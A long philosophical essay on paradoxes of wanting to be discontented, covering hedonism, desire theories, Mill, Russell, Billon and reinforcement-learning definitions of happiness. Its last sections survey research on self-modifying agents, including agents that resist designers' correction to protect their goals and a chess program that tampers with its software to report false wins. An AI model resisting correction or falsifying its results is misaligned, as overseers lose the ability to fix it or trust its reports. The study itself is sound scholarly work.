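
Azimipour and Naumov prove that sadness cannot be defined in terms of happiness. They compare two models, each with three worlds, in which every statement that doesn't mention sadness is true in exactly the same worlds. But a person is sad about something in one model and not sad about it in the other, so no statement that leaves out sadness can mean that the person is sad. Reversing all the preferences swaps happiness and sadness, so happiness cannot be defined in terms of sadness either. So on these definitions, being sad is not the same as failing to be happy.

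They also give axioms, such as that nobody is both happy and sad about the same thing, and that anyone who is happy about something knows that they are. They prove that the axioms are sound and complete, which means that we can derive from them exactly what the definitions guarantee.

The definitions imply that nobody can be happy about their own sadness. Suppose Mira is sad that it is raining. She knows that it is raining, and she prefers every dry world to every rainy one. In a dry world she isn't sad about the rain, since people can be sad only about what is true. To be happy about her sadness, she would have to prefer the actual world, where she is sad about the rain, to every world where she isn't, including the dry ones. But she prefers the dry worlds to the actual one. By similar reasoning, she can't be sad about being happy about something, or happy about *not* being happy about it.

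One person can be happy about another's sadness, though. If Sanaz and Pavel are the only players in the lottery and both know the result, Pavel is sad about losing exactly when Sanaz wins. The logic treats statements that are true in the same worlds as interchangeable, so when Sanaz is happy that she won, she is also happy that Pavel is sad, even if she bears him no malice.

The ban on being happy about one's own sadness looks too strict. A woman whose friend has died may be glad that she is grieving, because she would hate to feel nothing, though she would still much rather her friend were alive. The logic compares her grief with every alternative, including worlds in which her friend is alive and she has nothing to grieve about. Her gladness depends on a narrower comparison, between grieving and not grieving when her friend is dead.

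The logic also does not solve the paradox of desire. Mira's desire to be discontented is about all her desires, and the logic's language cannot express claims about everything a person wants or is happy about. The logic also fixes each person's preferences among worlds in advance, regardless of what they turn out to be happy about. It does show that a theory can require people to be happy only about what is true without contradiction. A contradiction also requires the person to have an attitude to some total or generalisation that depends on that attitude.

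### Whether pleasure is itself a kind of satisfied desire

The hedonist's escape assumes that we can separate how a person feels from what they want. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is pleasant if and only if the person feeling it wants to be feeling it. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends a similar view of being pleased about something, on which to be pleased that something is the case is to want it for its own sake while believing that one has it.

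There seem to be counterexamples to this view. Heathwood wanted a bowl of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and hated it when he got it. He replies that he stopped wanting it at the first bite, so he never wanted it and believed he was getting it at the same time. He also enjoyed an unexpected shoulder massage that he hadn't wanted beforehand. He says he began to want the sensations as soon as he felt them.

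If Heathwood is right, the best form of hedonism is also a form of the desire theory, one on which welfare consists in *believing* that one is getting what one wants. Some philosophers hold a similar view of happiness as a state of mind. *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction* (Feldman 2007) discusses Wayne Davis's theory that to be happy is to believe that one's desires are satisfied. Heathwood develops an improved version of the theory in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*.

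The paradox takes a milder form on this theory. Suppose Epimenides knows that he has no apple, which contributes −5.

- If he believes that his life is going badly, he thinks he has what he most wants. His welfare is +5, so his belief is false.
- If he believes that his life is not going badly, he thinks he has been denied what he most wants. His welfare is −15, so his belief is false.
- If he has no opinion, his desire for a bad life contributes nothing. His welfare is −5, so his life is going badly without his realising it.

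All three cases are consistent, since people can be wrong about how well their lives are going. But the contradiction returns for anyone who always knows how well off they are. Such a person would believe their life was going badly exactly when it was, so Bradley's original figures would apply again. This matters for Mira if she reasons so well that she is never wrong about her own happiness.

A hedonist can avoid this result by denying that pleasure consists of a desire and a belief. Epimenides could then know that his life was going badly, want it to go badly, and still take no pleasure in that. Heathwood objects that being pleased that something is true always involves believing that it is, and that this connection would be a mystery if pleasure were a separate basic attitude. A hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a sensation avoids this objection but faces other ones.

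### What hedonism costs

Suppose someone wants peace and quiet rather than pleasant sensations, gets it, and is perfectly satisfied with their life. If pleasure is a sensation, simple hedonism implies that this person is not very well off, which Heathwood finds implausible. Hedonists can avoid this implication by counting the pleasure the person takes in the peace and quiet, even if it involves no special sensation. This pleasure need not count for more when what the person is pleased about is true, so the change does not bring back Bradley's paradox.

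The businessman is a more serious problem for simple hedonism. As long as he never finds out that people hate him, the view implies that his life goes exactly as well as it would if they liked him. It also implies that a life spent in Robert Nozick's experience machine goes exactly as well as a real life with the same experiences. The obvious way to avoid these results is to give truth some weight, but that brings back Bradley's paradox.

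Heathwood thinks hedonists can explain our reaction to such cases. A deceived life may be high in welfare but low in dignity, virtue or achievement, and we may judge it unfavourably because of those defects. This explanation works best for the experience machine, where the person achieves nothing. It is less convincing for the businessman, because his work may be as good as anyone's and yet something bad seems to be happening *to him*.

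In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz raises a further objection to hedonism, based on the idea that wanting only pleasure can prevent a person from getting it. But Dietz argues that the same objection applies to the desire theory, so it gives us no clear reason to prefer either theory.

Other theories avoid both problems. An objective-list theorist could say that friendship is good for us whether or not we want it. The businessman's life goes worse because he lacks real friends, and wanting a bad life doesn't change whether he has them. But as Heathwood notes, on this view someone could hate everything about their life and still have a good one. Derek Parfit suggested combining the two approaches, so that what is good for us is to both have and strongly want things like love, knowledge and the awareness of beauty. Being badly off is not on Parfit's list, so satisfying a desire for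 it would not count. But because knowledge is on the list, the contradiction would return if a woman strongly wanted to understand her own life and realised that it was going slightly badly, unless the theory made an exception for self-knowledge.

Which problem is worse depends partly on how we weigh a contradiction against an implausible result. A theory that implies a contradiction about a possible person is false, however unusual that person is, whereas hedonists can at least argue that we have misjudged the businessman. But a small change, such as letting satisfaction or accuracy come in degrees, can often remove the contradiction. Simple hedonism cannot make deception matter without ceasing to be simple hedonism, and people who are deceived about their friends and families are far more common than people who want to be badly off. The paradox therefore supports hedonism for anyone who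 already finds it plausible, but does not give anyone else a good enough reason to conclude that the businessman is doing fine.

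## The view that contentment undoes itself

A hedonist can say that Mira feels happy while she has everything she wants, but the feeling may not last. On one view, people feel happy only while they lack something they want, so getting everything they want ends their happiness. If Mira is like this and knows it, she has a reason to want one of her desires to go unmet.

### Mill's question to himself

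The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in his *Autobiography*, describes asking himself a question much like Mira's. As a young man he wanted to reform the world, and he thought this made his happiness safe because there would always be more progress to make. In the autumn of 1826, when he was already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for could happen at that instant. The answer was "No!" He felt he had nothing left to live for, and a long depression followed.

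This is weak evidence about contentment, because Mill only imagined getting what he wanted, and he did so when nothing gave him pleasure. He also suspected that he had stopped caring about reform because his education had trained him to analyse his feelings until they wore away. If so, the reforms would not have satisfied any desire he still had.

But the crisis left him with a more general worry that if the reformers succeeded and everyone were free and comfortable, life's pleasures might stop being pleasures, because struggle and privation would no longer sustain them. He was even tormented by the thought that composers would run out of beautiful tunes.

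Reading Wordsworth in 1828 reassured Mill. The poems gave him a pleasure in nature and in shared human feeling that had nothing to do with struggle and would only become richer as people's lives improved. So he rejected the view that happiness depends on lacking something. If he was right about what he felt, at least some pleasures would remain even if every reform succeeded.

### Russell's claim as an argument

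Bertrand Russell defended the view in a popular book of 1930. In *Russell's happiness paradox*, Kohl quotes his claim that being without some of the things you want is "an indispensable part of happiness". Russell argued that human beings, like other animals, are adapted to a certain amount of struggle, so a man rich enough to satisfy every whim without effort is missing something he needs. He may conclude that life is wretched, since he has all he wants and is still unhappy.

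We can apply this to Mira as follows.

1. Nobody goes on feeling happy unless they lack something they want.
2. Mira wants to go on feeling happy.
3. Mira knows that premise 1 is true.
4. Anyone who wants something, and knows that it requires something else, has a reason to want that other thing too.
5. So Mira has a reason to want to lack something she wants.

The conclusion is that she has a reason to want to be *discontented*. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to want to be unhappy, because she wants discontent only as a means to feeling happy. If she found that it made her miserable, she would no longer have a reason to want it.

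She need not become badly off either. Suppose her beer, peanuts and weather contribute 20 to her welfare. She then takes up the violin and wants, with intensity 3, to play a sonata that is still too hard for her. On the desire-satisfaction theory, her welfare falls to 17, which is still high, and she may feel better than before.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected that there is something inconsistent about wanting to be without some of the things one wants. He compared it to saying that a man is wearing a glove on one hand, but on neither his left nor his right. Mira wants the beer, the peanuts and the warm weather, so there is no particular thing she wants to lack. Kohl replies that wants can conflict without contradiction, as when someone both wants and doesn't want a piece of cheesecake. He adds that Russell need only want there to be *something* that he wants and doesn't have.

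That rewording answers Kenny, but it returns Mira to the liar paradox, because wanting there to be something she wants and doesn't have is the same as wanting to be discontented.

Kohl also suggests that the desire to lack something may be a second-order desire that regulates first-order ones. This works better because Mira can want one of her *first-order* desires to go unmet without contradiction, and Russell's reason supports that desire. He thought people need something to struggle for, and a lack that consisted only of a logical paradox would give her nothing to struggle for.

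With this desire, contentment does undo itself. Mira is discontented if she has no first-order lack. If she takes up the violin, she gets the lack she wanted, but she is still discontented because she wants to play the sonata and can't. Kohl accepts that someone like Mira may never be completely satisfied, though she could still have a relatively successful and full life.

However, a person can struggle for something and still get it. Suppose Mira will master the sonata next year. Skow assumes that a desire about the future is already satisfied if it will come true. On that assumption, Mira already has what she wants while she practises. She can then be content and still struggle, so premise 1 is false if struggle is all that happiness needs. The premise is more plausible if a desire counts as unmet until the desired thing happens. Even then, it supports wanting to be *temporarily* without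 something, which is much less surprising.

### How this differs from the paradox of hedonism

Mill also drew a better-known lesson from his crisis. He decided that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others or an art practised for its own sake. His remark "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so" is a classic statement of the paradox of hedonism.

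That paradox is about pursuing happiness, whereas Mira's problem would be keeping it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* makes the same distinction and questions whether happiness must lead to boredom. Someone who tires of one pleasure can switch to another and return to the first later.

Dietz compares three explanations of the paradox of hedonism. One is that we are bad at predicting what will make us happy. For instance, people tend to overestimate how much a higher income will please them and underestimate how much a longer commute will bother them. Another is that some of the greatest pleasures come from love and friendship, which are unavailable to anyone who acts only for their own pleasure. Neither explanation would apply to every possible reasoner, because a perfect forecaster would not make these mistakes and some other creature might enjoy hiking more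 than friendship.

Dietz's own explanation applies even to ideal reasoners. He borrows from Heathwood the idea that being pleased requires wanting something and believing that one has it. He also assumes that a rational person believes something only on evidence that it is true whether or not they come to believe it. A rational, well-informed person who wants only their own pleasure must therefore believe that they are, have been or will be pleased in order to be pleased. But nothing else could please them, so they would have no evidence for this belief that didn't depend on their holding it.

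Dietz compares this person to a patient who knows that her pill is a placebo but will recover only if she believes it will cure her. Unselfishness doesn't help, because if two lovers each want only the other's pleasure, neither has independent evidence that the other will be pleased.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this explanation because it depends on Heathwood's theory of pleasure, which pleasant surprises like his massage seem to contradict. Its preferred explanation is that we make mistakes in pursuing pleasure, and that thinking about it too much gets in the way. It cites experiments in which researchers asked people to try to feel happier while listening to an ambiguous melody or watching a cheerful film clip, and the attempts backfired.

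None of these explanations is a problem for Mira. Even on Dietz's explanation, she has something to be pleased about, because she wants a cold beer and can see that she has one.

In a later paper, Dietz describes a "paradox of desire satisfaction", in which someone who wants only states that involve the satisfaction of their own desires will not get them. Mira would be in this position if she stopped caring about the beer, the peanuts and the weather, and wanted only to be content. The comparison with the truth-teller left open whether such a desire is satisfied. To conclude that it is not, we have to add the natural assumption that a desire can't be satisfied merely because it is satisfied. This assumption gives Mira a good reason to keep wanting things other than contentment.

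### Between want and boredom

Schopenhauer thought that having particular desires was the problem. He wrote that life "swings like a pendulum to and fro between pain and boredom". Billon reconstructs the argument in three steps.

1. Unfulfilled desires make us less happy, and if nothing compensates for this, our lives are not happy.
2. All our current desires are unfulfilled, because a desire vanishes once we fulfil it.
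3. So anyone who has desires is unhappy.

If the second step is right, Mira's original situation is impossible. She can't have three satisfied desires, because she stops wanting each thing as soon as she has it. She could be content only by having no desires.

Schopenhauer believed that she would then be bored. Some of his interpreters, whom Billon cites, think this boredom involves a second-order desire to have particular things to want. On that reading, someone with no first-order desires is discontented because they want to want something. Once they find something to want, they are discontented because they don't have it yet. They can move back and forth between these two states without any contradiction.

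Billon thinks the argument fails as it stands. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because some pleasures, such as enjoying an unexpected piece of music, don't depend on desire and might make up for what we lack. The second premise is also false, because a desire can survive its fulfilment if we don't know we have fulfilled it.

Billon's most interesting objections are to the first premise. Sometimes we enjoy an unfulfilled desire. For example, Billon wants to spend his next holiday in Japan, and he likes thinking about it even though he may never go. He calls this an "erotic" attitude, after its most obvious examples. Other times we lose hope of getting what we want and stop suffering from not having it, which he calls a "mourning" attitude.

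Studies of patients provide evidence for mourning attitudes. Dialysis patients report moods almost as good as other people's, yet they say they would give up nearly half of their remaining years to have normal kidneys. People with colostomies show no significant difference in mood from people without them, but would give up almost 15 percent of their remaining years to have normal bowel function. So these patients adapted while still wanting their health back. In one study, patients with permanent colostomies adapted, but those whose colostomies might still be reversed did not.

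Billon then revises the argument so that it applies only to rational people.

1. If someone rational has unfulfilled desires, they are not fully happy. If some of those desires are rational and demanding, they are unhappy.
2. All of a rational person's desires are unfulfilled.
3. So a rational person with desires is not fully happy, and one with demanding rational desires is unhappy.

A desire is "demanding" if there is always more that one could do to satisfy it, like the desire that nobody starve.

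The new second premise relies on the view that desires are dispositions to act. Trying to bring about what is already the case is pointless, so a rational person drops a desire once it is satisfied. If Mira is rational, she does not want the weather to be warm, because it already is.

But she might still put her hand over her glass of beer if the waiter tried to take it. Billon answers that wanting to *keep* something is wanting to have it in the future, and that this desire is not yet satisfied. Skow would count the desire as already satisfied if she is going to keep the beer. Acting on it still isn't pointless if she will keep the beer only because she guards it. So on Skow's view, she can rationally have a satisfied desire.

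The premise also conflicts with Heathwood's theory of pleasure. If both were right, a rational, well-informed person could hardly be pleased about anything in the present. Billon avoids this by separating liking from wanting. He enjoys riding his bike because he likes it, not because it fulfils a desire. He cites evidence that liking and wanting depend on different systems in the brain, which would also explain why addicts can crave things they no longer enjoy.

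To defend the new first premise, he first argues that a rational person with desires always has some that they will do their best to satisfy. One is the desire to satisfy at least one of their desires, since the opposite desire, to satisfy none, would defeat itself. He then argues that people don't do their best unless failure makes them less than fully happy. He draws here on the Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological generalisation that some anxiety or discomfort improves performance, although too much can harm it on complex tasks.

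Billon also argues, more intuitively, that to do our best we must care about the result, and that caring means being disposed to feel bad if we fail. But a person can have that disposition without feeling bad. A surgeon may care enormously about an operation and remain calm throughout because it is going well. The revised premise therefore depends on the empirical claim about anxiety, which Billon accepts has exceptions. That claim is about how humans tend to be, so it may not apply to every rational being with desires.

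Even if Billon is right, his conclusion gives Mira no reason to want to lack something. It implies that unfulfilled desires will make her *less* happy if she pursues them rationally. Russell's advice works best for desires we can enjoy while they are still unfulfilled. Billon thinks enjoying them this way is slightly irrational, because people who play with a desire tend to put off satisfying it.

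### Happiness as reward above expectation

Some researchers have tried to define happiness precisely enough to calculate it. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, where a reward is a number that the program receives at each step. They leave open whether such a program feels anything. Their definition of its happiness at a given step is

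happiness = *r* + *γV*(new) − *V*(old)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived. *V*(old) is the total reward the agent expected before this step, and *V*(new) is the total it expects afterwards. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent receives a beer worth 1 every evening, and *γ* is 0.5. The correct total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An agent that has never had a beer expects nothing at first and gradually learns. For simplicity, the table ignores changes in its estimate during a single evening.

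| Total the agent expects | What happens | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The beer arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | The beer arrives | 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| 2 | The beer arrives | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 2 | No beer tonight | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 |

The beer is equally good every evening, but the agent's happiness falls to zero as the agent learns to expect it. After that, a missing beer makes the agent unhappy. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) explains habituation and distress the same way. It treats hope and fear as anticipated prediction errors, so they last only while the agent is uncertain or still learning.

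Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. If the agent's estimate is correct, *V*(old) equals the average of *r* + *γV*(new) over everything that might happen next, so subtracting it leaves an average of zero. Suppose a beer worth 2 arrives on half of all evenings, at random. The correct total is still 2. The agent's happiness is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 when the beer comes and 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 when it doesn't. In a world without chance, the agent's happiness is zero at every step.

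An expected happiness of zero is not unhappiness, though it seems to mean that a perfectly informed Mira could not be happy. An agent that knew it would suffer every day would also have an expected happiness of zero. Daswani and Leike also distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with the reward itself, so by their definitions Mira's hundredth beer may be as pleasant as her first.

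The result also doesn't give her a reason to want to lack something. Doing better than expected raises the score, so an agent that wanted a high score would have a reason to want low expectations. It could be happy at every step by always expecting less than the worst possible outcome. But Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not act sensibly. In one of their examples, a pessimistic agent stays where it gets nothing and has a happiness of zero. A slightly more optimistic agent accepts a single loss of 1, finds a place that gives a reward of 2 at every step, and is happy until it learns to expect that reward.

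The evidence for the definition is inconclusive. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a phone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles, and rated their happiness every few rounds. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, and a model that added up rewards did about as well, at 0.59. The two are hard to tell apart here because the average reward in the game was close to zero.

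### Why a learning agent might be hard to satisfy

Getting used to good things can be useful, even though it may be unpleasant. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents that learned from a weighted sum of three quantities: the reward, the reward minus what the agent expected, and the reward minus a level it aspired to. They assumed that this sum also measured the agent's momentary happiness.

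Suppose all three weights are 1, and an agent expects a reward of 1, aspires to 2, and receives 1. Its happiness is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. An agent that responded only to the reward would have a happiness of 1.

Dubey and colleagues found that agents with expectations and aspirations were less happy but learned faster, and did much better in a wide range of environments. Comparing rewards with an aspiration encouraged them to try new actions. Expectations helped most when rewards were rare or the environment kept changing. But agents did badly if their aspirations were too high, and if their options were all very similar, they stayed dissatisfied without improving.

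On this account, an agent's dissatisfaction is a means of getting more reward. It doesn't follow that an agent that already had everything it wanted would benefit from dissatisfaction, especially if its world never changed.

The agents Gershman describes in *Subjective functions* (2025) come closer to wanting to lack something. They choose their own goals, picking those from which they expect the most positive surprise. Gershman shows that the discounted sum of an agent's expected surprises equals the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's estimate of that value. Once the estimate is correct, the difference is zero and the agent has no more reason to pursue the goal. An agent that has learned its way through a maze has no interest in solving it again, however rewarding the exit is.

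Such an agent always looks for a goal that it doesn't yet know how to reach. This resembles Mira's desire for a first-order lack. It doesn't lead to a contradiction, because the goals are states of the world, such as being at the end of a maze.

Gershman also considers agents that care partly about value and partly about surprise. If such an agent gives value a quarter of the weight, a goal it knows is worth 2 still has an attraction of 0.5. So a familiar pleasure can keep some of its appeal.

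He connects the theory with research on how people get used to good fortune. Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people, and people often prefer rising pay to falling pay even when it adds up to less. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that people lose interest in whatever they have achieved. The dialysis patients' moods recovered while their desire for healthy kidneys remained strong, so people's moods can return to normal without any change in what they want.

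### Switching off boredom

The argument from lack depends on its first premise, that nobody stays happy unless they lack something they want. If that is true, it is because of how people's feelings work. A reasoner that switched off its boredom would be an exception. In the model that Dubey and colleagues use, switching off boredom means setting the weights on expectations and aspirations to zero, after which the hundredth beer makes the agent exactly as happy as the first.

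Switching off boredom could have drawbacks. Billon imagines a pill that would make him happy by giving him a mourning attitude towards all his unsatisfied desires. He thinks taking the pill might be rational, but that it would make him act irrationally afterwards, because he would stop trying to pass his exams or live a long life. Mira has no unsatisfied desires to neglect, so this drawback doesn't apply to her as long as nothing changes.

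If her world did change, she might be slower to adapt. A better beer might come on the market, and without boredom she might never try it. But she could still care about losing what she has. An agent that responds only to rewards still learns to act differently when the rewards stop.

The reply doesn't work if happiness is just reward above expectation. A well-informed reasoner's expected happiness is then zero whatever it does about boredom, and it can raise that only by becoming less well informed. But it is hard to see why Mira should care about happiness in that sense if she enjoys her beer as much as ever and would not want to be wrong about the future.

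Someone might object that a life without boredom would be too easy, and that Mira should want a challenge even if she could feel perfectly happy without one. If she does want a challenge for its own sake, she has a reason to leave her boredom switched on, or at least to find something difficult to do. But then she already wanted something that beer, peanuts and warm weather could not give her, so she was not content.

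## Whether a reasoner that can rewrite itself would give up its happiness

A reasoner with access to its own mind could make many changes besides switching off boredom, including making itself want to be unhappy. The usual argument that it would not do this is that it has to decide while it still has its old values, and by those values the change is a bad idea.

### Judging a change by present values

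Suppose Mira can rewrite her own mind. She values her felt happiness, which she expects to be 20 units a day. One possible rewrite would make her want to be unhappy from tomorrow. She would pour away her beer, move somewhere cold and feel −5 units a day. Over the ten days from tomorrow, she would get 200 units of happiness if she stayed as she is and −50 if she made the rewrite, so she doesn't make it.

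The rewritten Mira would be glad of the change. She might rate each of her unhappy days at 30, for a total of 300. But the Mira who is deciding wants happiness rather than high ratings, so that total gives her no reason to accept.

This argument assumes a lot about Mira. The table changes one assumption at a time, using invented figures.

| What changes | Staying the same | Rewriting | Her choice |
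|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | −50 | Stays the same |
| She rates each future by the values she would have in it | 200 | 300 | Rewrites |
| The rewrite would save a friend's life, which she values at 400 | 200 | 350 | Rewrites |
| She wrongly expects to behave as before | 200 | 200 | Either |
| She cares only about how she feels today | 20 | 20 | Either |
| A patron will keep her at 25 a day if she comes to want unhappiness | 200 | 250 | Rewrites |

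A property of a reasoner is *reflectively stable* if the reasoner, given the choice, would turn itself only into something that also has the property. In the first row, Mira's concern for her happiness is reflectively stable.

A desire to be unhappy could be just as stable, because the argument applies to whatever a reasoner already values. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When the AI examines this goal, it sees that having the goal leads to enormous cheesecakes, which is what it wants. In the same way, if Mira already wanted to be unhappy, she would turn down a rewrite that made her want to be happy.

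It also protects Mira's happiness only if she values being happy, and she could be happy without valuing it. In the original puzzle, she wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather. If a rewrite would stop her enjoying these things but she would still get them, none of her three desires would give her a reason to refuse it. Most people would refuse such a rewrite, but they want to enjoy their beer as well as have it.

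### Three ways to evaluate a changed self

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still pursuing it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and find that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

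Their agent has a utility function, which gives each step of its history a score between 0 and 1. At each step, it acts on the world and can also choose the utility function it will have next. It picks the action with the highest value, where

value = expected score at this step + *γ* × expected value of what follows

and *γ* is again a discount factor. This leaves open which utility function supplies the scores. It also leaves open whether the agent realises that changing its utility function will change what it does later. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these respects.

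- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future with the utility function it would have by then. Despite the name, it need not care about pleasure.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its changed self would choose.

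Suppose Mira's utility function scores each day by how happy she feels. Her days score 0.8 and *γ* is 0.5, so staying the same is worth 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + … = 1.6. She could instead adopt a utility function that gives every possible day a score of 1. She would then have no reason to look after herself, and from the second day on her happiness would be only 0.1.

| Agent | Staying the same | Rewriting | Choice |
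|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 1.6 | 1.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.9 | Stays the same |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. A hedonistic agent has no better plan than rewriting its utility function to give everything the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it also chooses optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by that function.

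Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal plan involves no modification. They show that, for realistic agents, no optimal plan involves a harmful modification.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means not harmful by the agent's original standards.

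A hedonistic agent gains nothing from the rewrite if it is perfectly happy, meaning that it already gets the top score every day and is certain that this will continue. Both options are then worth 2. If there is any chance of a beer shortage, though, the rewrite is worth more, because the rewritten Mira would give every day the top score, even a day without beer.

Even a hedonistic Mira has no particular reason to make herself want unhappiness. Wanting it would give her high scores only if she expected to be unhappy. For example, a prisoner with no hope of release could raise his score by making himself want misery, but someone on a sunny terrace would do better to want sunshine.

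A realistic Mira would keep her goal, but she might achieve it in a way we would not admire. The paper gives the example of a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility to 1. A realistic version doesn't use the command, because its future self would then stop trying to win. But the result does not rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software so that it reports false wins. Similarly, if Mira values only feeling happy, she might take a drug that makes her happy in a cold cellar.

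### How far the result reaches

The realistic agent makes no mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the result fails for agents that do. Self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially in agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future at the wrong rate. For example, if each new version of Mira secured 99 percent of the happiness that the previous one would have, then after a hundred rewrites she would secure about 37 percent of what the original Mira would have.

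Researchers are still working on more general results. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent "tile", meaning that they persist when the agent can modify itself. It sketches basic results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, roughly the theory that one should act on the plan one would have chosen before learning anything. *Tiling Without Omniscience* states a theorem that such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged, though it may be indifferent between the two.

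The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes the existing proofs as conditional results about idealised agents. It lists as an open question whether language-model systems that repeatedly revise how they improve themselves would keep to their authorised goals over long sequences of updates.

Stability also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what to value will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.

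*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve them. It relies on the fact that a basic goal provides no reason to keep that goal for its own sake. Wanting a beer, for example, is different from wanting to go on wanting beer. Mira usually has a reason to keep the desire, because she is more likely to get a beer if she wants one. If a waiter were going to bring her one anyway, she could lose the desire and still get the beer. So a reasoner normally preserves its values as a means to an end, and it has no reason to preserve them when doing so doesn't serve that end.

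### A reasoner that is merely content

The agents discussed so far all look for the best option. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected result is good enough. In an example from Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a satisficer aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, it is content and stops trying to make more.

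A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, because the result would be good enough. But it may also approve of building a maximiser, an agent that always seeks the best, for the same reason. So satisficing is not reflectively stable, unlike maximising a particular quantity. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will only build others that want the same.

The title of Armstrong's post suggests that satisficers want to change. A commenter objects that a true satisficer takes the first good-enough option it finds, so what it becomes depends on the order in which it considers its options. If that is right, a satisficer merely has no objection to becoming a maximiser.

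Suppose Mira is a satisficer who accepts any plan that she expects to give her at least 100 units of happiness over the next ten days. Staying the same would give her 200, and becoming a maximiser would give her 240. She could also rewrite herself to want to be unhappy, while a devoted friend's care kept her happiness at 12 a day, or 120 in total. She would accept all three plans, but she would still reject the original rewrite, which leads to −50. A satisficer would therefore avoid disastrous rewrites but could still accept one that makes her want to be unhappy.

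If Mira is merely content, she may have even less protection, because everything she wants concerns this evening. A rewrite that takes effect tomorrow won't warm her beer or take away her peanuts, so none of her desires gives her a reason to refuse it.

Having no objection to unhappiness is different from wanting it, and her choices would show the difference. Suppose she has to choose between a happy tomorrow and an unhappy one, and one of them comes with an extra peanut this evening. If she is indifferent about tomorrow and would like the peanut, she picks whichever day comes with it. If she wants to be unhappy more than she wants the peanut, she picks the unhappy day even if the peanut comes with the happy one.

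Indifference also avoids the paradox's contradiction, which comes from a present desire for discontent. Indifference is not a desire, so an indifferent Mira is still content.

Indifference can still have lasting effects. Suppose that each night Mira picks at random among four acceptable successors. Three are satisficers like her, and the fourth is the Mira with the devoted friend, who would keep her desire to be unhappy once she had it. The chance that Mira has not become this fourth version after ten nights is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. She would almost certainly end up wanting to be unhappy, even though she never wanted to acquire that desire.

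### Wanting something because wanting it helps

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's changes to itself affect the world only through what the agent then does. But other people often respond to what we want. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a while but do no lasting harm. You get the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. But you know you will have no reason to drink once you have the money, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

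MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that you should come to *want* to drink the toxin. We usually think a person has reason to want something if it is good, is of a kind they already like, or leads to something else they want. MacIntosh adds that a person can have reason to want something because *wanting* it leads to something else they want.

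You adopt the new desire as a means to the money, but you then want to drink the toxin for its own sake. So you still want to drink it once the money is in your account, and drinking it is then rational. MacIntosh adds that you should change your desires no more than necessary, so you need only become fond of the nausea that earns you a million dollars, not of nausea in general.

This argument can recommend wanting to be unhappy. The patron in the table would raise Mira's happiness from 20 a day to 25 if she came to want unhappiness. Her new desire would be frustrated, because she would be happier than ever. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, defends a similar choice. In that choice, you have no marbles and want as many as possible, and I offer you five if you come to hate marbles. If you agree, you will end up with five marbles you don't want. MacIntosh thinks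 you should agree, because you now want marbles and this is how to get them.

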